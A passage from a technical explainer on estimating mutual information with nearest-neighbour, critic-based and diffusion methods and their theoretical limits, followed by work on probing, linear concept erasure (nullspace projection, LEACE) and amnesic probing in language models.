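The KSG estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced in *Estimating Mutual Information* in 2004, estimates the ratio by counting nearby points. Define the distance between two pairs as the larger of the distance between their x's and the distance between their y's. For each pair, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, then count how many other points are closer than that in x alone (n_x) and in y alone (n_y). The estimate is

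ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

Suppose N is 10,000, k is 5, and n_x and n_y are both 100 at every point. If X and Y were independent, about 100 × 100/10,000 = 1 point would be that close in both x and y. There are actually 5, so the ratio of actual to expected points is about 5, and its logarithm is 1.6 nats. The digamma terms correct for the small counts and give an estimate of 1.5 nats.

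Neither n_x nor n_y can be smaller than k − 1, so the estimate never exceeds ψ(N) − ψ(k). With k = 1 this ceiling is about ln N + 0.58, or 9.8 nats for 10,000 pairs, however strongly X and Y depend on each other.

KSG also assumes that the density is nearly constant between a point and its neighbours, which fails in high dimensions because even the nearest neighbours are far away. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, give a simple estimate of the number of samples needed, N. If each coordinate has a range of A and the density has features as small as a, then N must be much larger than A/a raised to the total number of dimensions. If the features are half as wide as the range, N must be much more than a million for 20 dimensions and 10³⁰ for 100. Many traditional methods fail beyond about 10 total dimensions.

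### Telling matched pairs from shuffled ones

Neural estimators learn the ratio without estimating the densities. Shuffling the y's turns matched pairs into mismatched ones, which follow the distribution that X and Y would have if they were independent. A network T(x,y), called a *critic*, then learns to score matched pairs higher than shuffled ones. MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation) adjusts the critic to maximize the right side of

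I(X;Y) ≥ E_matched[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

Multiplying the density of every shuffled pair by e^T, then dividing by E_shuffled[e^T] so that the total is one again, gives a new distribution r. The inequality holds because the difference between its two sides is the divergence D(p‖r), where p is the distribution of matched pairs, and a divergence is never negative. The bound is exact when T is the true log ratio plus any constant.

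The NWJ estimator, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the logarithm of an average:

I(X;Y) ≥ E_matched[T] − E_shuffled[e^(T−1)]

Since ln u ≤ u/e for every positive u, this bound is never higher than MINE's for the same critic. Its advantage over MINE is that, for a fixed critic, averaging over a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of the bound.

InfoNCE resembles a multiple-choice test. It takes a batch of K matched pairs and asks, for each x, which of the K y's belongs to it:

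InfoNCE = average over i of ln [ e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ) ) ]

The estimate's expected value is also a lower bound on I(X;Y). The fraction inside the logarithm is at most K, the batch size, so the estimate is at most ln K. With batches of 128, it cannot exceed 4.85 nats, or 7 bits, because choosing correctly among 128 options demonstrates only 7 bits of information. An estimate of 20 bits would require batches of about a million pairs, and the critic would have to score all of the roughly 10¹² combinations in each batch.

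### Measuring how much Y helps to remove noise

MINDE, a newer method, uses the kind of diffusion model that generates images. It adds Gaussian noise to x in increasing amounts and trains a network to estimate the *score* at each noise level t. The score is the gradient of the log density of the noisy vector x_t, and it determines the best way to remove the noise. The version called MINDE-C learns one score from the noisy vector alone, s(x_t), and another with y as an extra input, s(x_t|y). Then

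I(X;Y) ≈ ∫ ½ g(t)² E‖s(x_t|y) − s(x_t)‖² dt

where g(t) sets how fast the noise grows. If y carries no information about x, the two scores are the same and the integral is zero. Otherwise the formula adds up, over all noise levels, how much knowing y improves the removal of noise. MINDE-J gets the same comparison from a model of x and y together.

An estimator that squares the difference between two learned scores does not average an exponential, and its estimates are not capped at ln K. But because the difference is squared, unrelated errors in the scores produce a positive estimate even when X and Y are independent.

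### No guaranteed lower bound can be large

MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE all aim at lower bounds, and one might hope that a cleverer bound would cope with large values. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that none can. Let B be any procedure that takes N matched pairs and returns a number. Suppose that for every possible distribution, B is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and N ≥ 50, with probability at least 0.96,

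B ≤ 2 ln N + 5

A million samples therefore allow a guarantee of about 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. To guarantee 200 bits, one would need around 10²⁹ samples.

The proof uses the fact that I(X;Y) never exceeds H(X) when X is discrete, so a valid lower bound on mutual information is also a valid lower bound on entropy. (For continuous variables, mutual information is the supremum over all ways of sorting them into discrete bins, so the same limit applies.) Given any distribution for X with a very large number of values, we can keep the 34N² most probable values and replace the rest with 34N² new ones that share the remaining probability equally. The altered distribution has 68N² values, so its entropy is at most ln(68N²), or about 2 ln N + 4.2. On samples from this distribution, B must stay below that limit 99% of the time.

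But B can rarely distinguish the two distributions. In both, every value outside the top 34N² has a probability of at most 1/(34N²). The birthday paradox calculation puts the chance that any of these rare values appears twice among N samples at about 1.5%. A rare value that appears only once doesn't indicate how many others exist. So B must nearly always stay below the same limit on the original distribution, however large that distribution's entropy is. The failure probabilities add up to 1% + 1.5% + 1.5% = 4%, which leaves the stated 0.96.

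McAllester and Stratos give a shorter argument for estimators that compare p, the distribution of matched pairs, with shuffled samples. Let q be the distribution of shuffled pairs, and suppose someone knows p exactly but has only N samples from q. Mix a small share, 1/N, of p into q. The divergence from p to this mixture is at most ln N, because the mixture's density is at least p/N everywhere. But with probability at least ¼, a sample of N pairs from the mixture contains nothing from p and looks just like a sample from q. A reliable lower bound on the divergence therefore cannot exceed ln N. MINE's formula can fail when rare shuffled pairs with huge values of e^T dominate the true average but don't appear in the sample. The original paper on MINE claimed that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos found a misapplied inequality in the proof and show that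 the corrected bound on the number of samples grows exponentially.

None of this affects an attribute with few values. The mutual information between a vector and 16 part-of-speech tags cannot exceed the tags' entropy of 3.61 bits, while the limit for 50 samples is 18.5 bits. For such attributes, a probe's loss on held-out data is still a good basis for a lower bound.

The theorem also allows estimates without a guarantee, and guarantees that hold only under assumptions about the distribution. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating H(X) and H(X|Y) by the cross-entropies of two trained models, then subtracting the second from the first. The difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, but it can be large. In their synthetic experiments, it did better than the lower bounds.

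### A perfect critic still gives noisy estimates

One might blame the neural estimators' failures on poor training. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that the trouble remains when the critic is perfect. Let ρ be the true ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)). Its average over shuffled pairs is exactly 1, but its average over n sampled pairs has a variance of at least

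(e^I − 1)/n

The proof uses Jensen's inequality. The average of ρ² over shuffled pairs equals the average of ρ over matched pairs, which is at least e raised to the average of ln ρ over matched pairs, or e^I. The mean of ρ over shuffled pairs is 1, so the variance of a single draw is at least e^I − 1.

An NWJ estimate contains this average, so its variance is at least as large. Getting the standard deviation down to 0.1 nats takes about 15,000 shuffled pairs when the true information is 5 nats, 2.2 million when it is 10, and 49 billion when it is 20. MINE has the same problem when n is large. Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits the critic's scores to between −τ and τ before exponentiating them. This reduces the variance, but the estimate is no longer a lower bound and can exceed the true information.

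For real data nobody knows the true value, so Song and Ermon propose checking whether an estimator respects basic properties of mutual information:

- For independent variables, the estimate should be zero.
- Processing X or Y should not raise the estimate, and appending a processed copy to the original should leave it unchanged.
- For two independent copies of the data placed side by side, the estimate should double.

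None of the estimators tested on images passed every test. Methods that model the densities performed poorly when mutual information was low, and failed the tests on independence and processing. Methods based on critics performed poorly when it was high, and failed the doubling test. InfoNCE fails the doubling test because its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is about 4.85 nats for batches of 128. It might correctly estimate 4 nats for one copy of the data, but it cannot reach 8 for two.

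### The 2026 benchmark

In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested seven estimators on harder data whose mutual information they knew. They created the data by taking simple pairs of variables with known mutual information and applying invertible maps to each variable, which change its distribution but not the pair's mutual information. They found "no universal winner" among the estimators.

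In low dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods outperformed the critic-based methods, especially when mutual information was high, and took far less computation. When mutual information was low, the critic-based methods stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples. The diffusion methods performed best with many dimensions and high mutual information, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when given too little.

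MINDE-C's accuracy can depend heavily on the shape of the variables' distributions. Foresti and colleagues tested it on X and Y with 64 coordinates each, where each matched pair of coordinates shared 2 nats, for a total of 128. With 100,000 training samples, MINDE-C estimated about 100 nats when the coordinates were Gaussian. When Foresti and colleagues transformed every coordinate from Gaussian to uniform, the estimate fell to about 50 nats, although the true value was still 128 because the transformation is invertible. A uniform density drops suddenly to zero at its edges, where the score becomes too steep for a network to learn well. Even 50 nats is more than the 28 that any guaranteed lower bound could have reached with that many samples, so MINDE-C's estimates can be useful, but they carry no guarantee.

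For tests on images, Foresti and colleagues paired each image with another of the same class. If paired images share only their class, and the class can be identified from every image, then the mutual information for ten equally common classes is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The table gives the error at that value. The MNIST images are raw handwritten digits of 784 pixels, and the CIFAR-10 photographs had first passed through a trained image network.

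| Estimator | MNIST, raw pixels | CIFAR-10, 16-entry embeddings | CIFAR-10, 512-entry embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Too slow | 0.00 | Too slow |
| WKL (also nearest-neighbour) | Too slow | 2.30 | Too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | Too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C | 0.51 | 0.12 | Unstable |
| MINDE-J | Unstable | 6.50 | Unstable |

The critics were nearly perfect on embeddings of CIFAR-10 photographs, which are more complicated than handwritten digits, but failed completely on the raw photographs. Embeddings cannot contain more information about the class than the photographs do, so the image network helped by making the class easier to detect. This is a favourable test, because the critics only had to detect the class, and image networks usually learn to separate classes. The result doesn't show that the same critics could measure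 everything two embeddings share.

In another MNIST test, the two images were related by brightness instead of class. When the true mutual information was 5 nats, MINDE-C was off by 0.93 nats, MINE by 2.30 and NWJ by 3.49. The method with the smallest error therefore depended on both the data and the kind of information shared.

### A limit from rounding

All the estimators levelled off at high values, even for a single pair of Gaussian variables, where there is an exact formula. If their correlation is ρ,

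I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

Sampling error does not explain this. With N samples, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about (1 − ρ²)/√N, which shrinks as ρ approaches 1. Propagating this error through the formula gives an error in I of about ρ/√N, which is at most about 0.01 nats for 10,000 samples, however high the true mutual information is.

Rounding errors do not shrink in the same way. When I is large, a small error in ρ causes an error in I about e^(2I) times as large, so an error of one millionth becomes 0.02 nats at 5 nats and more than 1 nat at 7. Foresti and colleagues take one millionth as the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At that precision, the highest correlation distinguishable from 1 corresponds to 6.56 nats, close to where their estimates levelled off. But just below 1, 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, which puts the limit nearer 8 nats. Using 64-bit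 numbers would raise it to about 18 nats.

This limit applies to information concentrated in one pair of coordinates. The 128 nats in the earlier test were spread over 64 pairs at 2 nats each, and rounding does no harm at that level.

Diffusion methods have a related problem because they always train on data with at least a small amount of noise, so they miss whatever information that noise destroys. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹ share 10 nats. If both have a variance of 1, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to each reduces the shared information to 5.5 nats.

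### When the shared structure is simple

Abdelaleem and colleagues accept that no estimator works for every distribution, but argue that many real problems are easier than the number of dimensions suggests. Two 500-entry vectors may share only a few underlying quantities, and the number of samples needed then depends mostly on how many they share.

To test this, they generated ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables that shared 4 bits in total. A fixed random network then turned the ten x's into a vector of 500 entries, and a second one did the same with the ten y's. The critic was a dot product, T(x,y) = g(x)·h(y), where g and h are trained networks that compress each vector to a few numbers. With 256 samples, fewer than the number of entries in each vector, the full procedure recovered the 4 bits almost exactly.

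When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 or 500 pairs of variables, even 100,000 samples were not enough for an accurate estimate. With 500 pairs, each pair shares only 0.008 bits, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Abdelaleem and colleagues derive a formula for Gaussian variables that gives the number of samples needed just to detect that some information is shared. It is one or two for 10 pairs, about 550 for 100 pairs and about 18,000 for 500. This number grows roughly with the square of the number of shared dimensions, divided by the information. These figures are optimistic because they ignore the additional samples needed to learn g and h.

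Their procedure includes several checks, because a neural estimator returns a number whether or not it has enough data. One check detects overfitting. As training continues, the estimate on the training data keeps rising, while the estimate on held-out data rises and then collapses. They stop training when the held-out estimate peaks, but report the training estimate from that point, whereas the usual practice in machine learning is to report the held-out value. They argue that the held-out value tends to be too low, provided that the critic is close to the best possible one. However, the number they report is no longer a lower bound on the mutual information.

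They also increase the number of outputs of g and h until the estimate stops rising, so that the critic has enough capacity. Finally, they divide the data into equal parts, using from 2 to 10 parts, repeat the estimate on each part, and plot the results against the number of parts. If the points follow a straight line, they extend it to zero parts, which represents unlimited data, and give an error range. If the points still curve too much after they drop the smallest parts, they report that the estimate failed.

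On 16,384 pairs of noisy MNIST digits that shared only their class, the procedure estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.32. Noisy CIFAR-10 photographs were harder. The estimate was still rising at about 100,000 samples with a network trained from scratch, but it settled quickly at about 3 bits with a pretrained image network. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it settled at about 4 bits. The maximum is 6.6 bits, but many of the classes look alike.

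Larger mutual information values need more care to estimate. When the true value was 8 bits, batch size limited InfoNCE's estimate to 7 bits, and SMILE overestimated badly as the sample grew. Abdelaleem and colleagues got accurate results by making the outputs of g and h random and penalizing deviations from a standard Gaussian, which stops the critic from memorizing individual samples.

The checks can detect when there is too little data, but not every other kind of failure. If Y is an encrypted copy of X, for example, the estimate would look stable and be close to zero for every sample size and every practical critic. Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line can mislead when the critic is too limited.

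The procedure can also count the shared dimensions, since the estimate should stop rising once g and h have enough outputs. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, found that dot-product critics overestimate the count. The count was five for Gaussian data with four shared dimensions, and much too high for eight clusters arranged in a circle, which have one shared dimension. When they replaced the dot product with a small network that receives both compressed vectors, the count was right in both cases.

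They also found a way to avoid training a separate critic for every size. They train one with more outputs than necessary and compute the singular values σᵢ of the cross-covariance between g(x) and h(y). These measure how strongly the two sets of outputs vary together in each direction. The effective dimension is

(Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ²

which is 4 if four singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Applied to videos of a swinging pendulum, with two past frames as X and two future frames as Y, this gave the correct answer of 2, for the angle and its speed. For a double pendulum it gave 4, also correctly. This number differs from the intrinsic dimension of the frames themselves, since it ignores anything in the past frames that doesn't help to predict the future ones. Gulati and colleagues note that it still depends on how one chooses X and Y, and on the success of the underlying estimate.

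Another approach is to learn the whole estimator from examples. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information to predict the value directly from a new dataset. On data with 2 to 32 dimensions and 10 to 500 samples, it needed about half as many samples as the next best method for a reliable estimate. Such a network learns to predict the average mutual information among the training distributions that could have produced the data. Its estimate therefore depends on the new data resembling the training data, and embeddings with hundreds of dimensions are well outside the range it was trained on.

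### The dispute over compression

A well-known dispute about how networks learn turned on estimates of this kind. The *information bottleneck*, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, is a method for finding a representation Z that keeps what matters in an input X for predicting a target Y and discards the rest. It minimizes

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where β sets how much information about X is worth keeping for each bit about Y. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated both quantities for the layers of small networks during training. They described a short phase in which I(Z;Y) rose, followed by a long one in which I(X;Z) fell, as if the network first learned the task and then forgot irrelevant details of its input.

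Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the second phase, compression, depended on the activation function. They found it with tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and +1, but not with ReLU units, whose outputs have no upper limit. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues had missed the compression because they had estimated mutual information poorly.

Better estimates of I(X;Z) could not have settled the matter. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that in a deterministic tanh network, I(X;Z) is either infinite or, for nearly all weights, equal to the input's entropy, so it stays the same during training. The plotted values changed because the researchers sorted the activations into bins before computing the information. Since the input determines the bin, the result is the entropy of the binned activations, which falls when more inputs land in the same bin.

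For example, suppose there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, which have an entropy of 12 bits, and a layer of three tanh units with 30 bins each, which gives 27,000 combinations of bins. If the activations are spread out early in training, most inputs have a combination to themselves, and the estimated mutual information between input and layer is close to 12 bits. If training then pushes every unit close to −1 or +1, only eight combinations remain in use, and the estimate is at most 3 bits. But the true value is still 12 bits, because outputs such as 0.99991 and 0.99987 are different numbers, and each input can still be identified from the layer's output.

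Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the plots had tracked clustering, in which the representations of same-class inputs move closer together during training. Without noise, this changes the geometry of the representations but loses no information. Geiger, in a 2022 review of this literature, also regarded the observed compression as geometric.

Later work has kept the idea of a bottleneck but usually adds randomness to make it meaningful. For example, Abdelaleem and colleagues use critics with random outputs and penalize the information that each compressed vector keeps about its input. They note that if the randomness shrinks to zero, these penalties become infinite and no longer depend on the embedding, which is the same difficulty that Goldfeld and colleagues identified. In 2023, Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between training and test error that gets smaller as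 a layer keeps less information about its input. Such a bound is no help for a deterministic network with continuous inputs if the information term is infinite.

Whether compression is desirable depends on the task. Pereg (2026), in *Information Theoretic Perspective on Representation Learning*, argues that a classifier can give every image of a class the same vector, but a network that sharpens blurry photographs cannot. If two cat photographs need different outputs and the encoder gives both the same vector, no decoder can get both right.

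## Removing an attribute, and testing whether the model uses it

Trained networks often keep attributes that their task does not require, as in the experiment that Belinkov describes. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran that experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless for the task, they kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many pairs from the full dataset. They then froze the networks and trained a probe with 200 hidden units to predict the tense of other sentences from the networks' vectors for them. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

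The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent for one of their designs, a recurrent network that averages its outputs over the sentence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Attribute | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, attribute constant | Random initial word vectors, ordinary data | Random initial word vectors, attribute constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
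| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making an attribute useless for the task changed the probe's accuracy by less than one point. Starting from random word vectors lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Much of what the probe found was therefore already in the word vectors before the network learned its task.

A network trained only on past-tense sentences doesn't need to encode tense, but its training doesn't penalize it for doing so either. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also tested a feature that varied throughout training but was irrelevant to the task. The network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and a random half of the strings had a c inserted. A probe could still detect the c in the vectors well above chance. Smaller networks solved the task equally well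 and kept less information about the c.

To find out whether a network uses an attribute, researchers remove it from the vectors and check whether the network behaves differently.

### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (2020), by Ravfogel and four colleagues, removes an attribute by training linear classifiers and deleting the directions they rely on. For an attribute with two values, a classifier has one weight vector w. Deleting its direction means replacing every vector z with

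z − w(w·z)/‖w‖²

The classifier then gives every vector the same score. But a new classifier can often still predict the attribute, because several directions may each carry part of it. So the method trains another classifier on the altered vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats until no new classifier beats guessing.

Each round removes at least one dimension, and more when the attribute has many values. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds on BERT to remove 18 part-of-speech tags. This removed 360 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, but a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag.

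*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, which removes the direction between the average vectors of two groups, hid gender in word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection. The single projection also changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

### Why the averages matter

This works because linear guardedness depends only on averages. A representation is linearly guarded when no linear predictor has a lower log loss than the best constant guess. Equal averages are sufficient for this, by the earlier argument from Jensen's inequality, and a short calculation proves that they are also necessary.

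Let pᵢ be the share of examples whose attribute has value i. Under log loss, the best constant guess gives each value its own share, and a linear probe makes this guess when all its weights are zero. If no linear probe does better, the loss must be flat at that point. Its derivative with respect to the weights for value i is then zero:

E[(pᵢ − 1{A=i}) Z] = pᵢ (E[Z] − E[Z|A=i]) = 0

where 1{A=i} equals 1 if A has the value i and 0 otherwise. Since pᵢ is positive, the average vector for value i must equal the overall average. The same formula, with its sign reversed, is the covariance between Z and the indicator for value i, so linear guardedness also means that no entry of the vector has any covariance with the attribute.

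A linear map P therefore achieves guardedness exactly when it sends every difference between these averages to zero. Many maps do this, including the one that sends every vector to zero, so we still need to choose one that preserves the rest of the information in the representation.

### The LEACE formula

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the map that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new. The solution is

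r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

where μ is the average vector. The matrix W *whitens* the vectors, which means that it rescales and mixes their entries until all have equal variance and none are correlated. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that correlate with the attribute after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula finds the part of z that carries the linear information and subtracts it. For 18 part-of-speech tags, this removes only 17 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues also prove that the same map is best for every measure of distance that comes from an inner product.

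For an attribute with two values, the formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the two average vectors and Σ the covariance matrix of all the vectors:

r(z) = z − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

LEACE subtracts a fraction of the difference between the averages. Up to scale, that fraction is what a linear regression predicts for the attribute. If the vectors already average zero and need no whitening, this deletes one direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of switching off a concept in a generative model is this special case of LEACE.

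A vector with two entries shows how the methods differ. Let A be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let n be independent noise with a standard normal distribution, and let

z₁ = A + n, z₂ = n

A linear classifier can read A perfectly by subtracting z₂ from z₁. The average vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so a linear map that guards A must send (1, 0) to zero, and its output can depend only on z₂. The best estimate of z₁ from z₂ is z₂, so LEACE returns (z₂, z₂).

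| Method | Result | Average squared change | Best linear accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nullspace projection | (n + A/2, n + A/2) | 0.5 | 69% |
| Two nullspace projections | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% |
| Deleting the direction between the averages | (0, n) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 1 | 50% |

Removing the attribute A completely takes two nullspace projections, because the first leaves some of it behind. LEACE recovers exactly what z₁ would have been without A.

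After LEACE erased gender from BERT vectors of short biographies, linear probes could predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between how often it correctly identified women's and men's professions fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 15.8 points. LEACE makes the average vectors for women and men equal, which does not guarantee equal error rates.

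### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic probing* (Elazar et al., 2021) tests whether a network relies on an attribute by erasing it from one layer, running the rest of the network on the altered vectors, and measuring how much the output changes. Because almost any damage makes a network worse, a control run deletes random directions instead.

Elazar and colleagues used nullspace projection in their part-of-speech experiment on BERT, which Belrose and colleagues repeated with both nullspace projection and LEACE. Nullspace projection damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Because nullspace projection had removed hundreds of dimensions, its result is weak evidence about part of speech in particular. Linear probes for part of speech do best in layers earlier than 11, so the layer where an attribute is easiest to read need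 not be the one where it matters most.

Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech from every layer of several language models. They fitted the erasers in order from the first layer to the last, each to vectors that the previous erasures had changed. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method, which does not account for correlations between entries, raised the loss to 3.24. Using that method alone would have exaggerated how much the model depends on part of speech.

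Even the LEACE figures may overstate the effect of removing part-of-speech information. The loss of Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20, although a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66. Losing part of speech should not make a model worse than that predictor. Some of the increase probably arose because later layers received vectors unlike any in training.

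### Grammatical number in BERT

The test is more informative when the network's task clearly requires the attribute. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri and colleagues hid the verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". To do so, BERT has to use the fact that "boy" is singular. They used nullspace projection to erase grammatical number from the vector of either the subject or the hidden verb, one layer at a time.

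Linear probes could read the grammatical number of unmasked nouns and verbs almost perfectly at every layer. But erasing number from the subject hurt BERT's choice of verb only up to layer 8, and erasing it from the masked verb hurt only after layer 9. This suggests that the subject's number has reached the masked verb by then, and that BERT no longer uses the subject afterward. A probe on the subject alone would have shown no change there.

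Lasri and colleagues also blocked the attention through which words exchange information. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the hidden verb could not attend to the subject, and by up to 40 when no word could. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence.

BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Deleting the number directions found for verbs from a noun, or those found for nouns from a hidden verb, had almost no effect on accuracy. This also answers the common objection that nullspace projection removes so much that any network would fail.

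### Two objections

A harder problem is that erasing one attribute also changes others that correlate with it. Suppose a vector's two entries are A and B, each equally often +1 or −1, and B equals A 90% of the time. The averages for the two values of A are then (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8), and LEACE returns

(0, B − 0.8A)

A network that reads only the second entry does not use A, but erasing A still shrinks the number it reads from ±1 to ±0.2 in 90% of cases. Its behaviour may well change as a result, and amnesic probing would then lead to the false conclusion that it uses A. Erasing random directions, or directions for other parts of speech, as a control would not reveal the mistake. Fitting the eraser on data in which A and B are unrelated would solve the problem, but such data may not exist.

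The same example illustrates the other objection, that nonlinear methods may still recover the attribute. The second entry now takes four values, −1.8, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.8. No linear probe for A has a lower log loss than a constant guess, but a lookup table of the four values identifies A every time. Even guessing A from the entry's sign is right 90% of the time, which is possible because guardedness limits a linear probe's log loss and not its accuracy. The later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they may also be able to recover A. If behaviour doesn't change after a linear erasure, the network may not need the attribute, or it may still use it in another form.

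Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a network keeps its accuracy after an attribute is suppressed, it does not need that attribute. This holds if the suppression is complete, but their own adversarial training did not suppress attributes completely. Belrose and colleagues address the worry about nonlinear readers by arguing that networks seem to store many features in linear subspaces, so linear erasure may be enough in practice. Linear erasure of grammatical number was enough to cause failures. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under such erasure would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly.

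### How much reaches the output

Another approach compares what a probe can read inside a network with what appears in its output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of coloured shapes and asked each model for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. The answer takes one bit, but before choosing a word the model computes a *logit*, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors inside each model and on its highest logits.

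The table gives accuracy in percent for the object in question in Qwen3-VL-8B. In practice, the top two logits are those for "yes" and "no".

| Attribute | Guessing | Best internal layer | Top two logits | About 35 top logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 85 | 14 | 84 |
| Size | 50 | 89 | 56 | 73 |

The question often named the colour, which makes that result less surprising. But the probes could also predict attributes that the question had not mentioned, though less accurately. They could estimate the number of other objects in the picture with an average error of 0.6 from the internal vectors and 1.5 from about 35 logits, compared with 2.0 for guessing.

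Many companies let customers see only the top 20 logits. In a simulation of that restriction, probes identified the colour 37% to 48% of the time, and some attributes were readable above chance after as few as 100 queries. Information can therefore reach the output, and leak to users, without determining the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues measured what is readable but did not test what causes the model to say yes or no.

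Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, put both quantities on the same scale to study *membership*, whether an example was in a model's training data. At each layer they asked how well a reader could predict the next token of a text:

- The *decodable score* is how much a trained linear probe lowers the log loss, compared with a guess based on token frequencies.
- The *used score* is the same reduction when the model's own output matrix, which normally reads only the last layer, takes the probe's place.

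The name "used" somewhat overstates what the score measures. The score was negative in early layers because the vectors were not yet in the form that the output matrix decodes. Later layers may still have used their contents.

Dai and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B on some mathematics problems and compared how the scores changed for those problems and for others. Ordinary fine-tuning raised both scores more for the training problems, and this gap grew with more rounds of training. A method that uses reinforcement learning to expose membership in the training data instead lowered the used score for all problems, but by about 0.2 nats less for the training problems. The decodable score showed no comparable difference, so a probe for what the vectors contain would have largely missed the change.

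To find where the effect arises, they ran the original and trained models side by side and swapped their vectors at one layer. On one of the two problem sets, the difference emerged between layers 8 and 20. On the other, it emerged after layer 8, but the estimates were too noisy to locate it more precisely.

### When the task and the attribute are associated

Erasure is also useful outside the study of networks, such as when a hospital wants to share embeddings for one task while hiding an attribute of its patients. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that methods such as LEACE have the wrong target when the task and the hidden attribute are associated.

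Their medical example uses 19,237 chest radiographs. The task is to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Of the images that show a tube, 88% also show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a good guess about the tube. The hospital can hope to hide only the *conditional leakage*, which is the information about the tube that the vector contains beyond what can be inferred from the diagnosis.

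Suppose a linear score averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not they have a tube. Across all patients, it averages 0.88 for those with a tube and 0.11 for those without. Global linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, and lowering the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77 would achieve this. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube would then average 0.77 lower than the rest, so the score would now reveal the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis.

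The general proof has the same form. Let T be the task label, 0 or 1, and let πₐ be the probability that T = 1 when the attribute is a. If a linear score has the same average g₀ or g₁ for each task label regardless of the attribute, its average for attribute value a is g₀ + πₐ(g₁ − g₀). The averages for the two attribute values differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀)

Global guardedness requires this to be zero. If the task and attribute are associated, π₁ − π₀ is not zero, so g₁ must equal g₀ and the score carries no linear signal about the task. In that case, an eraser that keeps a linear task signal can guard the attribute globally or within each task label, but not both.

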